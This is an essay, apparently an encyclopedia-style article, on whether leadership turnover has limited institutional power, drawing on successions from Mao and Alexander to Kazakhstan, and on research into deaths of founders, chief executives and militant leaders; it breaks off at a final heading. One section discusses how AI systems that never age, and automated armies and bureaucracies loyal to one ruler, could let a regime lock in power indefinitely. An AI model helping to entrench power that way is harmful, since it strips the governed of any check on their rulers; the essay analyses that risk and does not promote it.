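# Leadership turnover as a limit on institutional power, and whether it would survive advanced AI

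## How turnover could limit power

Leadership turnover is the replacement of the people who run an institution, through death, retirement, removal or the end of a term. Every state, company, church and army that lasts longer than a working life goes through it. Succession is the narrower event of a leading position passing from one holder to the next. Through a succession, an institution can lose some of the authority, knowledge or unity it had under the previous leader, and its purpose can change.

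Several writers on the long-term future argue that if ageing and death have kept every person and group from holding power forever, a technology that neither ages nor dies might remove that limit. Whether this follows depends on how much turnover has limited power in the past.

### The claim

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the strongest form of the claim in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He argues that people who wanted to control the future have run into three obstacles: they die, they cannot decide exactly what the next generation will value, and they cannot build an institution that will reliably carry out their wishes without them.

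The obstacles limit a ruler's power only in combination. A ruler who never died would need no heir. A mortal ruler's wishes could still prevail if every generation of his heirs wanted exactly what he wanted, or if he left behind an organisation that followed his instructions exactly. Rulers have tried to avoid death, with little success. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in an article on the risk of permanent totalitarian rule, recounts that several Chinese emperors experimented with elixirs of immortality, that Kim Il-Sung of North Korea received blood transfusions from young people, and that Nursultan Nazarbayev's research spending in Kazakhstan reportedly produced a yogurt drink. Naming an heir and writing a constitution have worked better, though not dependably. This is why MacAskill describes death as a "natural brake" on entrenched values and power structures.

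Death is only one brake among several, however. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks in *Weak point in "most important century"* why emperors and dictators who would have liked to keep their societies unchanged never managed it. He lists six reasons:

- **Ageing and death.** A powerful person can hand over to children or allies, but a lot changes in the handover, and a long enough period contains many handovers.
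- **Other population changes.** One generation replaces another, and values and the balance of power shift with it.
- **Chaos.** A government that is officially in charge can watch and control only a small part of what goes on.
- **Natural events.** The climate changes, or resources run short.
- **The search for improvement.** Most of today's governments do not even want to keep things as they are, because they answer to large populations who hope for something better.
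- **Competition between societies.** Complete control at home is no protection against attack from abroad.

Only the first two items on Karnofsky's list are forms of turnover. He thinks technology could weaken the first five items much more easily than it could end competition between societies, though he says he is far from confident in this reasoning. His list also makes it harder to credit turnover with the fall of past regimes. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four, and foreign armies ended both regimes before their leaders could grow old in office. The fact that no regime has lasted forever is therefore weak evidence that turnover in particular brings regimes down.

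A lucky state might escape invasion or famine for centuries, but it cannot escape leadership turnover for that long, and the small losses at each succession add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each succession has a 95 per cent chance of leaving the founder's main aims intact, independent of the others. The chance that the aims survive *n* successions is then 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls just below one half after 14 successions and to about 8 per cent after 50. For even odds over 100 successions, each would need about a 99.3 per cent chance of success. The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the odds never change. An institution may get better at successions with practice, and one that has written down its procedures may lose much less at its eleventh than at its first.

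### What turnover can weaken

A popular version of the claim comes from Charlie Chaplin's film *The Great Dictator*, in which a speech promises that liberty will survive so long as men die. *Forever Leaders* (Howard, 2024), a short post on the forum LessWrong, takes up the line and names Genghis Khan and Stalin among the figures whom death brought down. These are awkward examples, because each man's death ended his rule but not the power of his state. The Mongol empire kept expanding under Genghis Khan's heirs, and the Soviet Union outlived Stalin by 38 years.

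Leadership turnover might weaken the leader's personal hold on the institution, the institution's power over everyone else, or the aims the institution serves. These can change separately, as they did in China after Mao Zedong.

Mao died on 9 September 1976. The Asia Society recounts that he had passed over Deng Xiaoping, who was then in disgrace, and made Hua Guofeng his successor. Within a month, Hua moved against the Gang of Four, a radical faction that included Mao's widow. A party congress in August 1977 confirmed Hua as chairman and declared the Cultural Revolution over. According to Country Studies' *The Post-Mao Period, 1976-78*, the congress also elected Deng a vice chairman, but he was not content with the arrangement. In late 1978, at a meeting of the party's Central Committee, Deng launched a programme of market reform and opening to the outside world. The University of Vienna's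 *A Profound Political Turn* points out that he never became party chairman or prime minister.

Mao's personal hold on the party ended when he died, and his chosen heir kept real control for little more than two years. But the party kept its hold on China, suppressing the mass protests of 1989, and it still governs today. Its economic policy turned in a direction that Mao had spent much of his career opposing, which probably made the state stronger, since a richer state can usually do more. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, puts average growth at 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after his death. A before-and-after comparison of one country cannot prove that Mao's death caused the faster growth, but the figures do not suggest that the succession crippled the state.

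A state's rulers, power and values do not always change together. The Soviet Union lost its ruling party, its power and its official ideology within a few years of Mikhail Gorbachev becoming leader. No US president controls the government for long, yet the American state has become far more powerful. MacAskill himself says that the liberal values in the US constitution have lasted for about 250 years in a modified but recognisable form.

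Writers who say that turnover limits power often mean different things. Chaplin's line is about the dictator, while 80,000 Hours is mostly worried about the regime. MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than that of any particular person or regime. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. For example, a party that survives its founder's death by dropping his programme has lasted without achieving what he wanted.

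### From a vacancy to a weaker institution

Turnover could limit an institution's power through a sequence of events. A departing leader takes something with them, such as loyalty to the person rather than the post, unwritten knowledge, or private understandings that kept rivals at peace. Rivals then compete for the vacancy, which leaves them less attention for anything else. The winner wants something different from what the predecessor wanted. Outsiders, such as a foreign enemy, a domestic opposition or a commercial competitor, gain an opening they lacked under the old leader.

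China in 1976 fits most of this. Mao's authority had belonged to him more than to the party, so Hua could inherit his title but not his authority. The Gang of Four, Hua and Deng contested what was left, and Deng wanted different policies. But the last step never came, because no outside force could displace the party while its leaders fought. The sequence can be interrupted at any step. For example, an elected president leaves on a date known in advance, under rules that settle who comes next, and the contest over the post is an ordinary election. The order can also vary. Rivals may start manoeuvring years before an old leader dies, and sometimes a foreign enemy creates the vacancy.

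The sequence also combines two effects. Lost knowledge, quarrelling rivals and opportunistic outsiders all reduce what an institution can do. A successor with new aims may change its purpose without making it less capable, and a strong successor may do this more thoroughly than a weak one could.

Researchers can measure how much a successor's aims matter. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied national leaders since the Second World War who died in office. Economic slumps often cause election defeats and coups, so a change in growth afterwards proves little about the leader. The timing of a death in office appears unrelated to economic conditions, so it is close to a natural experiment. Jones and Olken found that a change of leader does shift a country's growth. The effect seems strongest in autocracies with few constraints on the ruler, as one would expect if such constraints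 limit a leader's influence. But growth is only a proxy for a government's aims, and it could change because of a successor's competence as easily as because of different aims.

### Where AI comes in

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Most current models learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, developers use examples to repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well. Those numbers, called model weights, determine how the model responds to inputs, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Weights matter for turnover because they are a file, and anyone who has the file can make an exact copy that does not age.

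*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and affect its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. It might, for instance, take actions on the web or delegate tasks to other agents. A program that not only drafts a decree but also circulates it, checks who has complied and instructs other programs to follow up is closer to an official than to a tool.

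Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Definitions vary, and the *Singapore Consensus* requires only that AI can do most cognitive work. The difference matters because a ruler whose AI could do most of the work of government would still depend on people for the rest.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims intended by those responsible for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that misalignment can mean a conflict with the intentions or values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI system that does exactly what a dictator intends could therefore be badly misaligned with the people he rules.

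Lock-in is a state in which some important feature of society has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. Change may still be possible, since the people in charge may be able to alter course but never choose to. For that reason MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which lock-in happens when uncertainty about how a feature will turn out in the long run drops sharply.

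Together, these points make each of MacAskill's three obstacles look less secure. Model weights can outlast any human body, alignment might fix the goals of the next generation of officials, and AI agents might carry out a person's instructions after that person has died. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let a leader manage with far fewer human supporters. It is less obvious that this would abolish succession, because developers replace AI models too, and somebody has to control the replacements. 80,000 Hours takes the danger seriously but estimates the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely at below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

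### Doubts about the premise

The most obvious objection is that many institutions outlive dozens of leaders. One reader replied to Howard that monarchies carried on for generations, so a king's death did not necessarily free his subjects. Another pointed out that dictators seldom rule until they die. Howard conceded part of this, answering that although death does not guarantee liberty, it does guarantee change, which at least keeps liberty possible. But the change can be slight. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years, through two successions, and autocratic regimes elsewhere often survive a ruler's death in office.

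The American case is harder for MacAskill because it is his own example and seems to contradict his third obstacle. The framers of the constitution died and could not choose what later generations would value, yet what they built carried part of their purpose forward for 250 years. His qualification, "modified but recognisable", matters here because how much an old institution seems to have drifted depends heavily on how finely its purpose is described. The framers' broad commitment to representative government has survived, but a good part of their detailed aims, which included slavery and a narrow franchise, has not, so a founder who cared about those details would have more cause for complaint.

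Another objection is that turnover can make an institution stronger, because a leader who has failed, or whose ideas have stopped working, does more damage by staying. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and others with better views replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works in the same way. There is a little evidence that states benefit from turnover. A July 2004 draft of Jones and Olken's study reported that growth appears to improve after autocrats die. The abstract of the 2005 version omits that finding and keeps only the broader result that leaders matter, so it would be unwise to rely on it. Still, the finding fits what happened in China. If Mao had not aged, he might have kept both his control of the party and his policies, and the party would probably have governed a much poorer country.

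## What leaves with a leader and what stays with the office

How much a leader's departure hurts an institution depends on how much of the leader's authority, personal following and unwritten knowledge the institution has already turned into something a successor can inherit. Hua Guofeng got Mao's title without his authority, because much of that authority belonged to Mao personally. When an American president dies, the vice president has the full powers of the presidency within hours, since they belong to the office.

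### Authority that belongs to a person

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber explained why some authority is hard to pass on by distinguishing three reasons people accept orders. Under traditional authority, people obey because their ancestors did. Under legal authority, they obey whoever holds an office under accepted rules, and only within the powers of that office. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they believe that person has extraordinary gifts, such as prophecy or heroism in war. Nobody appoints a charismatic leader, and when one dies, nobody else has an obvious claim to the same obedience.

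Weber thought that followers usually try to preserve the leader's authority, partly because they believe in the cause and partly because many now depend on the movement for a living. They convert it into offices and rules, a process he called the routinisation of charisma. They might decide that the leader's gift runs in the family, or that a ceremony such as ordination confers it on whoever holds a certain post. People can then obey an office-holder with ordinary gifts of their own. *The Succession Conspiracy* (Lansberg, 2006) applies the idea to family firms, many of which do not survive their founders, and identifies a lack of succession planning as one of the most important reasons.

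The early history of the Latter-day Saints, or Mormons, is a good example of routinisation. Joseph Smith founded the church in 1830, and his followers accepted him as a prophet who received revelations from God. In June 1844 a mob killed him in a jail in Carthage, Illinois, along with his brother Hyrum, a natural successor. Sidney Rigdon, Smith's surviving counsellor, offered himself as the church's guardian. James Strang produced a letter of appointment that he said Smith had written. Brigham Young instead argued that authority now lay with the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, a governing body he led as president. One of Smith's published revelations had described the Twelve as equal in authority to the church's presidency. Most members at Nauvoo, the church's main settlement, backed the Twelve that August, and Young later led the largest group of them to Utah.

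This left a lasting split in the church. Strang and Rigdon both led churches of their own, and in 1860 Smith's son became head of another. But Young's church eventually settled on a convention that the longest-serving apostle takes over, and it has since had more than a dozen successions without a comparable split. Smith's successors do seem to have lost some of his authority. The church's book of modern revelations, the *Doctrine and Covenants*, consists mostly of Smith's revelations and contains only one of Young's. This one church doesn't show that routinisation usually works, because movements that fell apart when their founders died are much easier to forget.

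### Power without skill

In *The Succession Problem*, Samo Burja, who founded the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, separates power succession, the transfer of control over an institution, from skill succession, the transfer of the ability to run it. Burja expects trouble when an heir holds every formal power but doesn't understand how the predecessor made the institution work, and also when a deputy understands this but lacks the authority to act.

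A new leader can have the title but not the power when the old leader is still around. Fortune (2026) describes the founder of an Asian consumer goods company who became its chairman and summed up his new role as "nose in, fingers out". Other departing chief executives have moved to different offices to show everyone that they had given up control. Skill is harder to hand over, because leaders often do not know how much they know. A founder may have learned over 20 years which supplier will wait for payment and which manager exaggerates, without thinking of this as knowledge worth writing down.

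Readers of Burja's essay objected that he gave no real examples of handovers, and that the two ways he describes for a succession to fail are not obviously more important than all the others. One reader argued that power in large organisations is spread over dozens or thousands of committed members, none of whom is critical to continuity, and that small companies fail more often because of growth than because of succession. If that reader is right, the distinction could still hold, but it would matter most in small, young organisations, where losing a leader should do the most damage.

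Armies show the distinction clearly. An incoming commander takes over the outgoing commander's full authority at a fixed hour, but not their local knowledge or the trust they have built. During the Vietnam War, the United States sent most of its soldiers for one year at a time, and officers often commanded a unit in combat for only about six months. John Paul Vann, an American adviser there, reputedly complained that his country had one year's experience ten times over rather than ten years' experience. British brigades in Helmand, Afghanistan, also replaced one another every six months. In both wars, each new group had to learn again which elders spoke for which villages, which officials were corrupt and what the previous unit had promised to whom. A handover file could list the names, but the elders had no particular reason to trust the new arrivals.

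The size of this loss is uncertain. Short tours limited exhaustion and spread the danger more fairly, and no comparable force in either war did the same job on long tours. The loss came from replacing soldiers and junior officers, so it would have occurred even if the top commander had stayed for the whole war.

### Firms that lose their leader

Companies offer better evidence because there are many of them and they file accounts. Boards tend to dismiss a chief executive when the company is already doing badly, so the useful studies, as with national leaders, look for vacancies or absences that poor performance did not cause.

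Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do entrepreneurs matter?*, used the deaths of company founders in Norway to test whether a founder still matters once the business is set up. A restaurant's founder, for example, picks the street corner, the menu and the staff, but someone else might then run the place equally well. From 16,127 firms with at least one employee, started by a majority owner between 1999 and 2007, they identified 205 whose majority owner died before the end of 2010. They matched each of these with a similar firm, started in the same year, whose owner had not died, and compared how the two groups changed from before the death to after it. This removes the effects of fixed differences between the firms and of changes in Norwegian business in general.

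A founder's death reduced the firm's chance of survival by about 25 per cent and doubled its chance of going bankrupt. Four or five years later the firms had not begun to catch up, though Becker and Hvide had expected a dip followed by a recovery. The final version of the research, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths and adds founders with smaller stakes. Small start-ups suffered mainly by closing. Larger ones were more likely to carry on, but their sales were about 60 per cent lower on average.

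Becker and Hvide found that a chief executive's death did much more harm to a firm if the chief executive had founded it. According to CMA Australia's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the effect was weaker where the founder had only put up money and did not work in the firm. So the harm appears to come mainly from losing the founder's own contribution, rather than from the few months of confusion that any sudden change at the top might cause. The 2015 draft also found that sales fell by more than employment, possibly because the remaining employees became less productive without the person around whom the firm had been organised.

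A firm may depend partly on other people's trust in its founder. Medeiros (2021) studied start-ups in Brazil, using confidential central bank data on their owners and lenders, and found that a founder's premature death raised the firm's probability of defaulting on its debts by 7 percentage points. Again, the result came mainly from founders who were also managers. The finding doesn't distinguish lenders' confidence in the founder from the founder's skill at earning the money to repay them, but the firm would lose either one when the founder left.

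A death both removes a leader and brings in a successor, so its effect depends on both people. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying chief executives who went into hospital, using data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. During a hospital stay the firm keeps the same chief executive but gets a different amount of that person's attention. Profitability and investment both fell. An earlier version of the study, cited by Becker and Hvide, put the drop in operating return on assets, a measure of profit relative to what the firm owns, at about one percentage point for stays of more than 30 days in a year.

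Bennedsen and colleagues found no similar effect on performance when other senior executives were in hospital. This is some evidence against the possibility that struggling firms make their chief executives ill, since other executives should then fall ill in bad years too. The evidence is only partial, because the chief executive may bear more of the strain. The result also suggests that senior colleagues could cover for one another more easily than for the chief executive. The effects of a chief executive's hospital stay were larger in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that depend on skilled people. The companies studied were mostly small and medium-sized, so the findings are weak evidence about multinationals.

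For large firms, the best evidence comes from share prices. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, identified 449 chief executives of listed US companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly, for example in car accidents. Investors could not have anticipated a sudden death, so the change in the share price, adjusted for movements in the wider market, shows how they compare the dead chief executive with the successor they expect.

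On average, investors expected a chief executive's death to make little difference to the company. Share prices fell by 1.72 per cent on the day of the announcement, but the change over four days was too small to distinguish from chance. But in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13 per cent, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11 per cent. Prices tended to fall after the deaths of young chief executives and rise after those of old ones, especially if they were founders. They fell by 5.92 per cent for young founders and rose by 7.04 per cent for old ones. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders may have more control or be harder to remove, which would magnify the effects of both good and bad leadership.

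Investors' first reactions predicted what happened to the companies. Over the next three years, the third of firms with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable firms, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Taken together, the sudden deaths had no average effect on whether a company failed or was acquired. Smaller and recently listed firms did worse on the stock market than large, established ones, as Burja's critic would expect.

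Replacing a founder can improve a young company if someone chooses the moment and the successor. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied start-ups backed by venture capital, whose investors often push founders out, and found that replacing founders improved performance. A simple comparison suggested the opposite, but investors may be more likely to replace the founders of companies in trouble. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 US states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from moving to rival firms. These changes altered the supply of outside managers for reasons unrelated to any one start-up. Their finding is compatible with the Norwegian results, because an investor who replaces a founder has usually looked for someone better, while a founder's sudden death leaves the firm with whoever is available.

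### Armed groups that lose their leaders

Governments sometimes kill or capture the leaders of armed groups in the hope that the group will collapse. Researchers call this decapitation and have disagreed for years about whether it works. *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012) argues that for it to work, the leader must matter to the group's success and a successor must be hard to find. The same conditions would apply to a company or a church that lost its leader.

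Price thinks terrorist groups usually meet both. Their leaders answer to no board and face few of the outside pressures that constrain a chief executive. The Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, a policy brief on the same research, adds that these groups are violent, secret and organised around values. Secrecy presumably makes it risky to write things down or introduce a deputy to everyone who matters. The version of the brief in Fair Observer explains that less capable successors also struggle to express the group's aims as well as the founder did.

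Much of the disagreement comes from how each researcher defines success. Jenna Jordan, in *When Heads Roll* (2009), asked whether a group survived for more than two years after losing its leader. She concluded that removing leaders is ineffective and may even prolong the life of groups that would otherwise have dissolved. Price objects that the two-year limit is arbitrary and asks whether losing a leader shortens a group's life at all. He compared 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008 and found that those that had lost a leader ended significantly sooner, after controlling for other factors. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), studied whole counterinsurgency campaigns and asked whether removing a leader helped the government win and reduced violence.

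Suppose a group loses its leader and dissolves five years later, when it would otherwise have lasted 15. Jordan's test counts this as a failure and Price's as a success. Johnston's measure would depend on what happened to the war in those five years. The researchers could therefore agree on every fact about the group and still reach opposite conclusions about the policy.

Johnston and Price also differ over how to show cause. Johnston criticizes earlier security research for looking at only one kind of case, with nothing to compare it to. He compared successful and failed attempts on leaders, and found that governments did better after the successful ones. Whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on luck, so this should come closer to isolating cause than Price's comparison of groups that did and did not lose a leader, which is more easily biased by how governments choose their targets.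 Governments may find it easier to reach the leaders of groups that are already falling apart, which would make decapitation look more effective than it is, or they may concentrate on the strongest groups, which would make it look less effective.

A group's age explains some of the mixed record. In an updated version of his article, Price reports that the effect of losing a leader shrinks as a group gets older, and may eventually disappear. Jordan has argued in later work that groups with a bureaucracy and local support are the most resilient. A group with separate departments for money, recruitment and fighting has several people who know how to keep it going, and written rules set out who is responsible for what. Older groups have had more time to build this structure and win local support. Another explanation is that the groups most dependent on one person collapse before they get old.

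Shining Path and Hamas fit the argument about bureaucracy better than the one about age, because both groups were between 10 and 25 years old when they lost their founders. Shining Path, a Maoist group in Peru, had built its ideology around its founder, Abimael Guzmán, and declined sharply after the police captured him in 1992. Israel killed Ahmed Yassin, the founder of the Palestinian group Hamas, in March 2004 and his successor within a month. But Hamas had committees, a political wing and a network of charities, and it won the Palestinian elections in 2006.

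### What stays with the office

Law and custom give most institutions several ways to outlast their leaders. A company is legally a person separate from the people who own or run it, so it can still own property, borrow money and sue after its chief executive dies. By contrast, under English law a partner's death dissolves a traditional partnership unless the partners have agreed otherwise. English law also treats some posts with a single holder in the same way as companies. A bishop's official property, for example, passes to the next bishop, not to the bishop's children.

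When a commander is killed or wounded, rank determines who gives orders, so soldiers don't have to decide during a battle. Deputies can act at once because they already know the current business and have some authority of their own. Vice President Lyndon Johnson took the oath of office about two hours after John F. Kennedy's death in 1963. Written procedures preserve routine knowledge, so a tax office does not need its director to remember how to assess a return, and most of its staff may never have met the director.

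These arrangements preserve the power to act better than they preserve the judgement needed to use it well. When John Ilhan, the founder of the Australian mobile phone chain Crazy John's, died suddenly in 2007, his company and its contracts survived him. According to CMA Australia, his widow sold her 75 per cent stake to Vodafone the following year for $150 million, and less than five years later Vodafone announced that it would close the stores. The chain might have closed anyway, since larger companies often absorb the brands they buy. But legal continuity did not preserve the business as Ilhan had built it.

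### Companies that never have to die

Most listed companies disappear within a few decades, even though the law lets them outlive everyone who works for them. This suggests that turnover may not be the main limit on how long institutions last. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. It found that a surviving company's chance of disappearing in a given year, called the hazard rate, hardly changed with its age. Half the companies were gone after about 10 years, though the estimates ranged from 7 to 12 depending on the method. At a half-life of 10 years, about one company in eight would be left after 30 years and one in 32 after 50.

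The database tracked each company from when it first reported sales, and the company counted as having "disappeared" when it stopped reporting them, even if its factories and staff carried on under another name. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 per cent of disappearances. Only 4.5 per cent were bankruptcies and 3.5 per cent liquidations. Another 15.2 per cent were companies that had left the stock market, and 28 per cent were classed as "other".

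A leader's death is not one of these categories, but it could have led to some of the bankruptcies and sales, though probably only rarely. Jenter and colleagues found 449 deaths of serving chief executives at listed US companies in 33 years, while Daepp and colleagues counted 14,268 companies that both appeared and disappeared between 1975 and 2009. The two samples do not match exactly, but even if every one of those deaths had ended a company, they would explain only about 3 per cent of the disappearances. On average, a sudden death did not make failure or acquisition more likely. The steady hazard rate also suggests that few companies die with their founders, since otherwise we would expect more of them to disappear as their founders reached old age.

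Retirement is harder to rule out as a cause, because an ageing owner with no heir may decide to sell, and the database would record only an acquisition. Family firms that never join a stock market may also depend much more on one person. But among listed companies, competitors and buyers seem to end far more firms than the deaths of their leaders do.

A few companies last much longer than these figures would predict. Daepp and colleagues calculate that, with a constant hazard rate of about 10 per cent a year, not one company in 100 million should reach the age of 200, yet several in Japan and Europe have. *On the Mortality of Companies*, a later paper, extrapolates from its data to a maximum age of 283 years without takeovers. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder that traced its founding to 578, far exceeded that age. According to tradition, the same family led it for some 40 generations.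 It went into liquidation in 2006 because of its debts.

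## Why succession leads to struggles

When a company's chief executive dies, the board usually has the authority to appoint a successor. In many autocracies only the ruler has that authority, and may have good reasons not to use it. This can lead to a succession struggle, in which rivals compete for a leading position that is vacant or soon will be. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that most departures of authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008 broke constitutional rules. Members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of these.

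### The heir dilemma

An autocrat who names an heir also creates a rival. The heir would gain if the ruler left early, and officials who want favours from the next ruler begin to court him. Over time he gains enough of a following to seize power. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown prince problem in 1952.

A ruler who names no successor, on the other hand, risks losing his supporters' loyalty. Autocrats keep generals and ministers loyal by sharing the rewards of power, but an ageing ruler's promises lose value if nobody knows whether the next ruler will honour them. Most supporters would rather keep the regime going than risk a fight, because the winner may kill or imprison the losers. But they cannot unite behind a successor without knowing who it will be, which Kokkonen and Sundell call the coordination problem. Those who expect a fight prepare for it, and some may move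 against the old ruler while he is alive, hoping that others will rally to whoever acts first.

Choosing a weak heir solves only part of a ruler's succession problem. *The Successor's Dilemma in Authoritarian Regimes* argues that a successor needs a power base to carry on the ruler's legacy, but that a ruler tends to treat a successor who has one as a threat and remove him. Mao tried both strong and weak heirs. Prospect recounts that Liu Shaoqi died in prison and Lin Biao in a plane crash, after each had been next in line. Hua Guofeng was too weak to threaten Mao, and largely for that reason he could not hold off Deng Xiaoping.

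When a ruler names an heir, the other contenders learn that they have been passed over. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, argues that earlier research overlooked these rivals, for whom a coup may now be the only route to power. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe seemed to be preparing his wife, Grace, to succeed him. In November 2017, soon after he dismissed his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, the army removed Mugabe, and Mnangagwa took his place. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, mention a similar case in Egypt, where many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand power to his son Gamal turned part of the elite against him before the 2011 revolution.

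### Alexander's generals

Alexander the Great died in Babylon in June 323 BC, aged 32, without naming an heir. Later writers claimed he left his empire "to the strongest", though this may well be an invention. His wife Roxana was pregnant, and his closest male relative was a half-brother, Arrhidaeus, whom ancient authors describe as mentally unfit to rule.

Perdiccas, the leading officer in Babylon, wanted to wait for the birth of Roxana's child, but the infantry wanted Arrhidaeus as king. The two sides nearly fought before they agreed to have both. Arrhidaeus became Philip III, and Roxana's son became his co-king, Alexander IV. Neither could govern, so Perdiccas governed for them. He had the infantry's leader killed and divided the provinces among the other generals.

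The generals could probably have held more territory together than apart, but each had reason to fear that whoever controlled the kings would turn on the rest. Ptolemy, who had received Egypt, seized Alexander's body on its way to Macedonia and kept it, which strengthened his claim to be Alexander's heir. Perdiccas invaded Egypt to stop him, lost many of his men trying to cross the Nile, and was killed by his own officers. Antipater, the elderly governor of Macedonia, took over as regent. When he died in 319, he left the post to another officer instead of his son Cassander, who went to war for it.

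By this time, whoever held the two kings could use them against everyone else. Alexander's mother, Olympias, had Philip III killed in 317, and Cassander had Olympias killed the following year. In about 310, when Alexander IV was nearly old enough to rule, Cassander had him and Roxana killed. With the royal family gone, the generals began to call themselves kings. Antigonus, who came closest to reuniting the empire, died in battle against a coalition of the others in 301, and the last of the main rivals died in 281.

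The wars destroyed Alexander's family and split his empire, but Macedonians continued to rule the people he had conquered. Ptolemy's descendants, for example, governed Egypt until 30 BC. Even an adult heir might not have kept the empire together, because it was barely a decade old and had few institutions apart from the army.

### When it pays an heir to wait

A named heir should be patient when waiting is worth more to him than attempting a coup. Suppose that the ruler's office is worth 100 to the heir, the ruler has a constant yearly chance *m* of dying, and the heir discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. Waiting is then worth 100 × *m*/(*m* + 0.10). If a coup has even odds, and he gains 100 at once if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, it is worth 40 on average.

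If the ruler has a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, the heir can expect to wait 20 years. Waiting is then worth only 33 to him, so he strikes. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected wait is 10 years and waiting is worth 50, so he stays loyal. He switches from striking to staying loyal when the chance reaches about 6.7 per cent.

A ruler who did not age would therefore give the heir more reason to strike. If such a ruler had a 1 per cent chance of dying each year from accident or illness, waiting would be worth about 9, and the heir would do better to attempt any coup with more than about a one-in-four chance of success. But the ruler's other supporters might become more loyal, since they would have less need to worry about what happened after his death. A coup might also have much less than a one-in-four chance of succeeding if the ruler had spent a century putting loyal people in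 charge of the army.

An heir has less reason to wait if he might die or lose the ruler's favour before he can succeed. If the ruler has a 10 per cent chance of dying each year, and the heir has a 5 per cent chance each year of dying or losing favour first, waiting is now worth 100 × 0.10/(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05), or 40, the same as the coup. Elderly heirs are therefore more dangerous than young ones, and any heir is more dangerous if the ruler keeps changing his mind about the succession.

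The economist Gordon Tullock concluded in 1987 that an autocrat should choose someone much younger as his successor, ideally his son. A son of 20 whose father is 45 can expect to rule for many years after his father dies of old age. This works only because the father ages. If the father kept the health of a 45-year-old indefinitely, the son would reach 45 himself and be no closer to the throne.

Even a young heir may lose patience waiting to rule. Henry II of England had his eldest surviving son crowned as joint king in 1170 but gave him no land of his own to govern. Three years later the son, then 18, joined a large rebellion against his father, who was 40 and in good health. The rebellion failed, and the son died six years before his father.

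### Kazakhstan's handover

Nursultan Nazarbayev tried to escape the dilemma by handing over most of his duties while he was still strong enough to supervise his successor. In March 2019, after 29 years in power, he resigned as president of Kazakhstan. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the speaker of the upper house of parliament and a career diplomat with no large following of his own, became acting president. Tokayev won an early election that June with Nazarbayev's endorsement.

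Nazarbayev remained chairman of the Security Council and leader of the ruling party, and kept the constitutional title of Leader of the Nation. His daughter Dariga took over Tokayev's old post as speaker, and the capital was renamed Nur-Sultan in his honour. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count Nazarbayev, not Tokayev, as the country's real leader until January 2022. They also report that many people thought Vladimir Putin saw the arrangement as a possible model for his own retirement.

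On 2 January 2022 a rise in fuel prices set off protests in the oil town of Zhanaozen. The protests spread quickly, drawing on much older grievances, and by 5 January crowds had stormed government buildings in Almaty, the largest city. That day Tokayev accepted the cabinet's resignation and took Nazarbayev's place as head of the Security Council. He called in troops from a Russian-led military alliance, and on 7 January said he had ordered the security forces to shoot without warning. More than 200 people died in the unrest.

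Tokayev also used the crisis against Nazarbayev's allies. The authorities arrested Karim Massimov, the head of the intelligence service, and a court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe how the rest of the elite rushed to declare loyalty to Tokayev. In a video on 18 January, Nazarbayev described himself as a pensioner. By the end of September, a referendum had removed his special status from the constitution and the capital had regained its old name, Astana.

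Nazarbayev's safeguards depended on officials continuing to take his orders when the president wanted something else, and they stopped once he no longer looked like the stronger of the two. Jiang, Xi and Xie argue more generally in *In the Shadows of Great Men* that an ageing leader's plans for the succession restrain the next leader only for a time. In this case the restraint lasted less than three years. Tokayev was also unlike Tullock's patient young heir. He was 65 when he became president, only 13 years younger than Nazarbayev, and the protests gave him a better chance to take full control than he could have expected in an ordinary year.

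### Kings and their eldest sons

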